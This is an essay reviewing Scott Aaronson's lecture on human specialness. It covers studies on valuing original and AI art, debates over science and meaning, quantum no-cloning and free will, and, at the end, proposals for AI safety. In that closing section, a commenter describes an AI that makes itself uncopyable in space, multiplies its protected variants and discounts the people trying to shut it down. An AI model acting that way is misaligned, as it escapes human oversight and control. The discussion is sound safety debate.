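*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people prefer original artworks, two of which Jarrett (2012) describes in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*. In one of those two, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. People who were told that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence valued the paintings about equally, while those who were told that one artist had copied the other valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high.

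In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor or a furniture maker. They valued a sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand instead of using machinery, and the difference grew when the sculptor had made only one. The method mattered far less for furniture.

People seem to value a work more when only one is made, which supports Aaronson. But Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015), in *The Mind in the Object*, concluded from six experiments that neither uniqueness nor scarcity explains why people prize handmade and original art. They argue that people value the maker's control over how a personal expression became this particular object. They imagine a program that generates unique Mondrian motifs that no expert could tell from the painter's own. Each would be as scarce as a real Mondrian, yet they expect people to value it less. If they're right, people would also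 value the deleted model's poem less than a human's, even if both were equally scarce.

These intuitions also vary between cultures. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Americans gave an original painting an average value of 75.8 and an identical duplicate 38.5, while Indians gave them 69.9 and 57.0. The gap was almost three times as wide among the Americans, though only about thirty people from each country judged the painting. Aaronson's forecast about "our intuitions" may come true more in some places than in others.

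More recent experiments keep the work the same and change what people believe about who made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set, 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped write it, largely because it then seemed less authentic. The penalty was consistent but small. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* puts the average drop at 6.2% and leaves open whether it will last.

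Part of the penalty may come from what *Struggle Premium* (2026) calls the effort heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's worth by how much work it seems to have taken. *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, a 2026 experiment on short online content, found that people valued content less when it was labeled "AI-generated" because the label made it seem to have taken less effort. A "human-made" label didn't raise valuations compared with no label, presumably because people already assumed a person had made the content. If AI work becomes the norm, that assumption could fade and the "human-made" label might start to raise valuations.

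What people say about AI writing may not match what they do. In 2025 Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. They rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. The result is a problem for Aaronson because he was talking about people's behavior, specifically what they would frame, share and follow.

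These label experiments all concern who made the work. To test the effect of the refresh button directly, a researcher would have to show two groups the same AI picture and let only one group click to generate more.

Outside the laboratory, people often see pictures without a label showing whether a human or an AI made them. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI, and asked readers which ones humans had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed the answers of 11,123 people, half of whom got no more than 60% right. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favorite, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between pictures and between people. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favorite, and many of them believed a human had made it.

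The data can't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a human made it, or thought a human made it because they liked it. Either way, a preference for human work can only guide people's choices if they can tell which work is human. That makes watermarks like the one Aaronson designed more important to his argument than he suggests in the lecture.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicted that musicians and philosophers will compete with AI by putting as much personal meaning as they can into their work. When Taylor Swift sings about love, he said, listeners care that she is a woman in love, and AI can't copy that. His prediction depends on the artist's biography, so it would hold even if Swift released a song every day.

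### A real Monet and a story about the Israelites

In May 2026 an anonymous artist known as SHL0MS posted on X a cropped image of a real Monet, one of the *Water Lilies* from around 1915. He said he had just generated it with AI in the style of Monet, and asked people to describe in detail what made it inferior to a real one. According to Fortune (2026), he also attached X's "Made with AI" label. Commenters complained of muddled greens and a lack of depth, and one wrote more than 700 words on its shortcomings. Aaronson called this "one of the greatest social experiments of all time".

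It was a poor experiment. No second group saw the image labeled as a Monet, and the question described the picture as inferior. Respondents were self-selected, and several deleted their comments once they learned the truth. It also didn't fool everyone. The painter Kendric Tonn called the picture "a very credible Monet", and the art historian A.V. Marraccini recognized a late Monet from the brushwork. Still, it's striking that the critics looked for faults in the paint. On Aaronson's theory, they could have granted that the picture was lovely and added that AI could make many more like it.

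In the same blog post, Aaronson described asking GPT-5.5 Pro for a story about the most ancient Israelites, as riveting as the Bible but consistent with the archaeology. It was the first AI story he had wanted to read more than once. He knew that the model could write a thousand like it, and that he could then count which tropes came up most. He wrote that it felt silly to make so much of the first one, "and yet somehow I did." He also posted the story for his readers, though any of them could have asked for their own.

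A commenter named Avi called the story "utter AI slop" and objected that its first line implied a time before any god had a temple, although people of that age had temples. Even if Avi is right, Aaronson's reaction counts against his own forecast, because he felt drawn to the thousand other stories and still cared about this one. One reader's experience doesn't refute a prediction about society, and Aaronson had thought up the prompt himself, which he allows in the lecture as a reason to share. But his reaction suggests that a good enough story can make people forget, at least while they read it, that they could generate others.

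### Does the argument reach science?

In a comment on the lecture, Mateus Araújo asked Aaronson what he would do once AI could prove any theorem he could, only faster and more elegantly. Aaronson answered that he had addressed what humans would still be for, and that not liking his answers was "a different objection". Araújo replied that he had addressed it only for artists. He accepted that people might well value art because it is scarce and took up part of someone's life, but asked whether everything else would become pointless, and whether Aaronson himself would give up research and become a writer.

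The lecture strengthens this objection. In it, Aaronson says that Einstein was the first person smart and lucky enough to find relativity, and that others would have found it later. A scientist who finds a law of nature isn't committing to one of a thousand equally good laws. Some proofs are more beautiful than others, but the theorem is true whoever proves it. When another commenter, William Gasarch, asked what field he would advise his daughter to enter, Aaronson suggested looking for one with scope for creativity, and admitted that if AI made this advice obsolete, he wouldn't know what to replace it with.

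By September 2026, Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need his proofs. His remaining reasons for proving things were enjoyment and edification, neither of which depends on scarcity.

Some mathematicians have tried to apply a version of the refresh-button idea to science. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving authors credit only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as choosing the problem or creating a concept. Anything the tools can reproduce would get no credit, even if a human did it by hand. This may be a sensible way to assign credit now, but authors would get less of it as new models became able to reproduce more of their work.

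In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post on Aaronson's blog, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that a machine can help people explore questions but can't decide what matters to them. This argument doesn't depend on what the next model can do. There are endless true theorems, most of them without direct practical use, and they are significant because people value them. Mathematicians used to rely on famously hard problems for much of this judgment. Now that proofs are easy to produce, he says, they have to decide openly what is worth doing, and changing the standards is part of their job. Similarly, if alchemy made gold easy to produce, appraisers wouldn't be cheating by valuing it less.

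This argument answers the charge of goalpost-moving for judgments of value, but not for claims about what AI can do. In May, Aaronson had wondered whether to dread a future in which mathematicians were left, at most, with deciding which questions are interesting and understanding the AI's answers. Braverman, by contrast, sees deciding which questions are interesting as central to the work.

In effect, Braverman applies Aaronson's "executive decision" to a whole field. That could go wrong: just as the Beatles changed what people wanted to hear, an AI that proposed most of the questions and explained most persuasively why they mattered could change mathematicians' taste, even if they kept the final say. Braverman's best protection against this is his insistence that plenty of people keep doing mathematics themselves, since otherwise their judgment won't be credible. Litt (2026), in *A beginning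 for mathematics*, argues that human understanding can deepen even as new results depend on it less, but worries that that understanding will stall if universities don't adapt.

### Whether anyone needs to be special

In his lecture, Aaronson asks whether anything will be special about humans and what we are still for. A commenter, Barney, pointed out that the second question doesn't depend on the first. The world's strongest man isn't upset that some animals and machines are stronger. Barney wrote that most people never push forward any "cosmic frontier of achievement", and that being special was never what made life worth living.

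Harvey Lederman, a philosopher and friend of Aaronson's at the University of Texas, worked out a similar view in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 guest post on the blog. He starts from his own dread that AI will make all the discoveries. He argues that being first isn't what matters. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he still saved people. He also thinks some truths are good to understand even if someone else discovered them first.

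Work that meets other people's needs is harder to replace, and Lederman thinks losing it would be a real loss. But he thinks love, friendship and projects that people choose because they are hard, like running a marathon, could more than make up for it. He also expects superintelligent machines to make fabulous art that would help fill our lives. Aaronson forecasts nearly the opposite. Abel's readers, who would pay as much to finish the AI story, are a small piece of evidence for Lederman's view.

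Jason Polak, commenting under the essay, objected that this is a sheltered academic's view, and that most people can't find real meaning in games. Lederman answered that academics, himself included, may be worse than most at finding meaning outside their jobs. He compares what he expects to lose with the dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife's family lives. The dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, but the young people no longer speak them, and some buy their chestnuts in a store. Even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, when meals were less certain, but they still grieve what has been lost.

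## Uncopyable minds: the argument from quantum physics and its use in AI safety

The argument from scarcity depends on each person having one life that nobody can run again. In the lecture, Aaronson admits that this might change. Tiny robots might one day repair our cells, or record the information in them so that a thousand doubles of each of us could live on in computer simulations. A person would then be as easy to copy and restart as a chatbot.

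Nobody can scan a living brain in that much detail today, but Aaronson doesn't rely on that. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) points out that people can answer any practical difficulty by imagining better robots. An obstacle that no imagined technology could overcome has to come from the laws of physics, and he thinks quantum mechanics may supply one.

### The No-Cloning Theorem

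A quantum state, such as the direction of a photon's polarization, is the fullest description of a system that quantum mechanics allows. Under the No-Cloning Theorem, no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because measurement reveals only a little of the information and generally destroys the rest.

The proof uses the overlap between two quantum states, a number c that measures how alike they are. For two photons, c is the cosine of the angle between their polarizations, so it is 1 if the polarizations point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and 0.6 if they are about 53 degrees apart. The proof needs two facts: quantum processes never change the overlap between two states, and the overlap between two pairs of states is the product of the overlaps between their corresponding members.

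Suppose a machine takes in a photon and a blank and puts out two copies of the photon. The photon is in one of two possible states with overlap c, and the blank is the same in both cases, so the overlap going in is c × 1 = c. The overlap coming out is c × c = c². The machine can't change the overlap, so c must equal c², which is true only if c is 0 or 1. If c were 0.6, for example, 0.6 would have to equal 0.36. If the machine itself ends up in a different state in each case, that multiplies c² by a number less than 1 and makes the mismatch worse.

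Copying is still possible when c is 0, which is why computers can copy data. The 0 and 1 in a memory chip are perfectly distinguishable, so a machine can read them and write them again. Someone who knows how a state was made can also make another one, because the theorem rules out copying only for unknown states.

### The fork

Whether any of this applies to people depends on how much detail you need to capture a person. Aaronson distinguishes two possibilities. The first is that the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", a level of description at which neurons either fire or don't, and the quantum events underneath are irrelevant noise. A scanner could then read everything that matters, and the No-Cloning Theorem wouldn't prevent copying it.

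Copying only the neurons might be enough for a good likeness of a person, while a new instance of the same person might need detail down to the molecules. A scanner fine enough to record that detail would disturb the states it was recording, so an exact copy would be impossible. Physics would still allow the person to travel by quantum teleportation. The sender measures the original together with half of an entangled pair of particles and radios the result to a receiver, who uses the other half to rebuild the state. In the old puzzle about a machine that rebuilds you on Mars, someone has to decide what to do with the person left behind on Earth. Quantum teleportation avoids this problem because the measurement destroys the original.

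Aaronson thinks such puzzles are a good reason to care which possibility is true. In one, which he adapts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an experimenter puts you to sleep and flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes you in a white room. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each one in an identical white room. You wake up in a white room. Many people say the chance of heads is still one half. Now suppose that, after heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue. If being copied doesn't affect the odds, then waking in a white room is a thousand times more likely after tails than after heads, and the chance of heads falls to 1 in 1,001. Many people find that absurd, but they can't consistently answer "one half" in both cases.

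If nobody can copy minds, nobody will ever face this bet. Aaronson doesn't treat that as evidence that minds can't be copied, since copying could be possible even if it creates problems for philosophers.

### Unknown is different from random

Aaronson also connects uncopyability to free will. He disagrees with the many people who have tried to find room for free will in quantum randomness. If you know the state of a radioactive atom, quantum mechanics gives you the exact probability that it will decay in the next hour. A person's choices would be random but not free if they followed such a law.

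Aaronson is interested in what happens when nobody knows the initial state. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for uncertainty to which no well-founded probabilities apply. For example, there are no agreed odds on whether we will meet an alien civilization in the next 500 years, whereas almost everyone would give the same odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now.

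Kevin Van Horn, commenting on the lecture, doubted that Knightian uncertainty is a real category. He argued that, at least in finite cases, everything you know fixes a single correct probability for an event, which is the share of the remaining possibilities in which it happens. The 2013 essay answers a similar objection. People can use the rules of probability to update their beliefs, but two rational people can start from different beliefs, and nothing in physics determines whose starting beliefs about the beginning of the universe are right.

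Aaronson looks there for his unknown states. In the lecture, he says that particles have been flying around since shortly after the Big Bang, and that some of them get into our skulls, where they may sway our decisions. In the essay, he calls such states "freebits". A state counts as a freebit only if it has no traceable source that an observer could have inspected. If odd photons turn out to come from a drifting laser in the next room, they don't qualify, because an observer can measure the laser and work out the probabilities.

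The best-known candidates are photons of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that has travelled through space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But an observer might have been able to measure the hot early universe that emitted them. It would also be strange if people lost their freedom by going down a deep mine that blocked the radiation. Aaronson concludes that these photons can't be the full explanation, and he doesn't have a complete one.

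### How far he goes with Penrose and Hameroff

Stuart Hameroff, an anesthesiologist, had spoken at the same conference the day before. He and Penrose hold that quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, produce consciousness. Penrose also believes that these events let the brain do what no computer can, and he uses this to explain mathematicians' insight into the consistency of their axioms. Aaronson says he gets off "their train to Weirdville" at the first stop. He agrees only that quantum mechanics might matter to personal identity, and says we all but know that neurons are the right level for describing thinking.

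His essay gives three reasons to doubt that the brain is a quantum computer. Entangled states last at most seconds in laboratories near absolute zero, so they would hardly last in a hot, wet brain. Quantum computers are good at tasks like factoring huge numbers, which was of little use to our ancestors on the savannah. Finally, a conscious quantum computer would be just as mysterious as a conscious ordinary one.

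The physicist Max Tegmark quantified the first of these in 2000. He estimated that quantum superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last only 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the brain's processes take a thousandth of a second or more. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modeled the wrong process. Their corrected figure was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still too short, but they argued that the cell might shield the microtubules and so make the superpositions last longer.

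This dispute matters much more for Penrose and Hameroff than for Aaronson, whose hypothesis requires an unknown quantum state to survive only until it reaches the brain. The state can then decohere immediately, provided that the brain amplifies the result.

### Can one photon change a decision?

The essay describes how that might happen. An electron in the brain absorbs a photon, which slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the gates that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut, the neuron fires, and so do others.

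Neuroscientists model these channels as random, but the randomness may come only from ordinary heat and jostling. When the philosopher Mark Balaguer asked several of them whether the randomness was ultimately quantum, Christof Koch said that nobody knew, and Sebastian Seung said it was more a question for physicists. Haim Sompolinsky, who doubts that such fluctuations play any role in thought, wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

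One objection is that weather also amplifies small disturbances, so by the same argument a thunderstorm would have freedom. Aaronson replies that a good forecast already averages over millions of unmeasured butterflies, so one more would hardly change a 23% chance of a storm in Shanghai. A brain may be different, because a single neuron on the edge of firing could lead someone to a decision that changes the rest of their life. This is plausible, but he offers no measurement to support it.

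He also required the amplification to be fast enough to matter, but didn't know whether it would take seconds, hours or days. The photon also had to leave no other visible trace, or an observer could use that trace to learn about the photon and predict the decision. He thought fifty years of neuroscience and physics might bring real progress on these questions.

### Gerbils, lava lamps and computer chips

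Even if unknown quantum states do affect our decisions, noise affects computer chips too. A commenter on the lecture, Concerned, pointed out that heat and radioactivity sometimes flip bits in them. Aaronson joked that this would give GPT "a nonzero but extremely tiny amount of 'free will'". His serious answer was that engineers can cleanly separate a chip's computation from its noise, while nobody knows how to do this for a brain.

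Aaronson tested this distinction with a thought experiment. A computer runs a program that converses as well as a person, and whenever it can't decide between two answers, it chooses by checking which way a gerbil in a box has run. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the Knightian sense, so is the program. But it would be silly to say that the gerbil gives the program freedom, and the same objection applies to saying that noise in our neurons gives us freedom. Aaronson considered this the most serious argument against his view. He replied that the same program still runs if you remove the gerbil, whereas in a brain the noise and the thinking may be impossible to separate.

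Aaronson conceded that minds may be copyable after all. The smallest details that matter to thought could be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which the No-Cloning Theorem applies. Robots could then record all the thinking and lose only the noise. The reply therefore depends on the same unanswered question as the fork.

The argument also allows for uncopyable machines. Another commenter, Kifla, imagined future AIs running on cheap hardware whose designers tolerated random errors. Aaronson answered that if nobody could separate the errors from the computation, such a machine might be uncopyable too. He added that observation can refute a claim of uncopyability but never prove it.

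Ben Standeven objected that bacteria and quantum computers can't be copied either, and nobody wants an AI to value them as highly as people. Aaronson said he valued a "well-marbled" mixture of intelligence and uncopyability, which excludes bacteria because they aren't intelligent. It also excludes an AI that takes some of its input from a lava lamp, because you could disconnect the lamp. The essay suggests why an AI on a quantum computer might not qualify. If its makers know how they prepared its state, they can prepare it again.

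### Scratches on a Stradivarius

Probably the most damaging objection came from a commenter called Signer, who argued that people remain themselves after losing a few neurons, so their identity can't depend on an exact quantum state. Another commenter, John K Clark, noted that if it did, you would become someone else with every sip of coffee.

Aaronson compared a person to a Stradivarius violin. Perhaps no one today can make another violin that sounds like it, but a scratch doesn't make it worthless. Signer answered that if a scratched Stradivarius is still the same violin, then a copy of a person can also have small inaccuracies and still be the same person. The no-cloning theorem rules out perfect copies, but not a copy that differs from you no more than you differ from who you were an hour ago.

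Aaronson then changed his argument. A scratch, he said, is part of the history of one object, while a replica is a new object built from recorded information. Your brain today developed continuously out of yesterday's, and at no point did a string of bits contain everything needed to produce it. This is a reasonable view of identity, but it makes the No-Cloning Theorem much less important, because if being the same person depends on continuous history, even a perfect replica isn't you.

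### Is unpredictability a kind of freedom?

Mateus Araújo wanted his brain to be "as deterministic as possible", so that his decisions would come from him. He found it outrageous to suggest that unknown quantum states make him free, and didn't mind if a good enough brain scan could predict him. Aaronson replied that unpredictability is a precondition for free will, though not the same thing. If a computer holds enough information to predict your choices, he argued, they reside in that computer as well as in you. Araújo was unmoved, and said that a simulation of him would think the same thoughts and be just as free.

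Another difficulty is that particles left over from the Big Bang seem no more "you" than a roulette wheel does. Aaronson's answer starts from the fact that the basic equations of physics work equally well forward and backward in time. We say that the past causes the future because events leave records, but a photon that has touched nothing since the early universe has left none. Aaronson suggests that we could therefore say your decision today helps to settle what state that photon was in all along. He shows that this needn't lead to contradictions, but he calls himself skeptical of the whole picture.

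Later in 2024, in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson located human specialness "(such as it is)" in what "might be" the uncopyable, unpredictable and unrewindable nature of our minds. Vanessa Kosoy objected under the post that she decides things for reasons, which makes her largely predictable. Aaronson replied that people often have good reasons for each of two choices, and that the act of deciding may create a preference that wasn't there before.

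Kosoy also imagined a scientist who kidnaps a baby, Alice, replaces the unknown quantum states in her brain with ones he has prepared and recorded, and returns her before morning. Alice grows up, becomes a computer scientist and has three children. Should her husband stop thinking of her as a person if he finds out? Alice may still be uncopyable, since she has been absorbing new unknown states ever since and the records would only let the scientist make another baby. But hardly anyone would need to work that out before deciding that she is a person, which suggests that we don't judge personhood by uncopyability.

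Aaronson has never claimed to have won these arguments. Partway through the comments on the lecture, he wrote that half a dozen commenters had left his hypothesis "lying bloodied on the ground", though he said it might still recover.

### What it means to murder a copy

The moral argument doesn't need all this physics. In the lecture, Aaronson asks what it would mean to "murder" an AI when thousands of servers hold copies of its code and weights. With humans, he says, "at least it really means something to murder us!" He asks whether you would have to delete every copy of the AI. It seems odd that the answer should depend on whether there is a printout in a closet on the other side of the world.

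He had worked out a fuller answer in 2013, when he worried that his theory might one day lead him to shoot a robot pleading for its life. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. Deleting the last copy of a simulated person should therefore count as murder, while deleting one copy of many is at worst like damaging property. This rule has the advantage that people can apply it without knowing whether the simulation is conscious.

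It also has an awkward consequence. If a copy has been running on its own for a year, the rule forbids deleting it, because no backup contains that year of memories. But if the backup is only a minute old, deleting the copy destroys almost nothing irreplaceable, even if the copy is terrified and begs you not to do it. Anyone who thinks the fear itself matters will still want to know whether the copy is conscious.

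### A religion for AIs

Aaronson ends the lecture by proposing a way to use uncopyability for AI safety. He starts from a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, that until we know how to make AI share our aims, perhaps we should build powerful AIs only on noisy analog hardware, so that an evil one couldn't easily copy or improve itself. Hinton calls such computing "mortal" because what the machine learns works only on the device that learned it and is lost when that device fails. Aaronson expects many people to think "fat chance", since copyable AI will be so much more convenient and profitable.

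So he proposes leaving the AIs copyable and teaching them to respect minds that can't be copied. Developers would instill this as a "new religion", using RLHF and standing instructions. Its first commandment would be to look for sources of creativity and intelligence that nobody can copy or back up. An AI must not destroy or enslave them, or "upgrade" them to digital form against their will. It should give them as much autonomy as possible, and even defer to their wishes. Governments would require this of all AIs until someone finds a better solution.

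He gives the AIs two reasons. The first is that humans get only one chance. The second is that nobody can disprove that unknown quantum states give humans free will and sentience, whereas an AI can disprove this about itself. He says "I'm not sure" whether this would help. He also warns that human specialness is no defense against an AI that doesn't care about it.

A commenter named JaredS described how an AI might obey the commandment and still be disastrous. It could rebuild itself from analog optical parts in space, shielded from the sun but open to the cosmic microwave background, which would make it at least as uncopyable as we are. It could then make ten thousand approximate versions of itself, each unique and entitled to protection, and regard the people trying to shut it down as less valuable. More generally, JaredS advised training an AI to value what you care about rather than something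 that happens to correlate with it.

Danylo Yakymenko objected that people constantly hurt one another, so an AI that had to respect everyone might conclude that it should never intervene. Aaronson replied that an AI that didn't kill us would at least be a step in the right direction, but agreed that building one to protect us from other AIs looks much harder.

The proposal also ties people's safety to an open question about the brain. If neuroscientists found a clean digital layer, both reasons would weaken, because people could have backups and the story about unknown quantum states would be false. The commandment would still forbid scanning anyone against their will, but an AI that had taken the reasons seriously might see less point in obeying it. A commenter named Krishna objected that what an AI should do to make a good world shouldn't depend much on uncertain facts about human brains.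 He wrote that if the aim is to stop it from killing people, other reasons matter more to his own moral intuitions, such as the fact that people are conscious.
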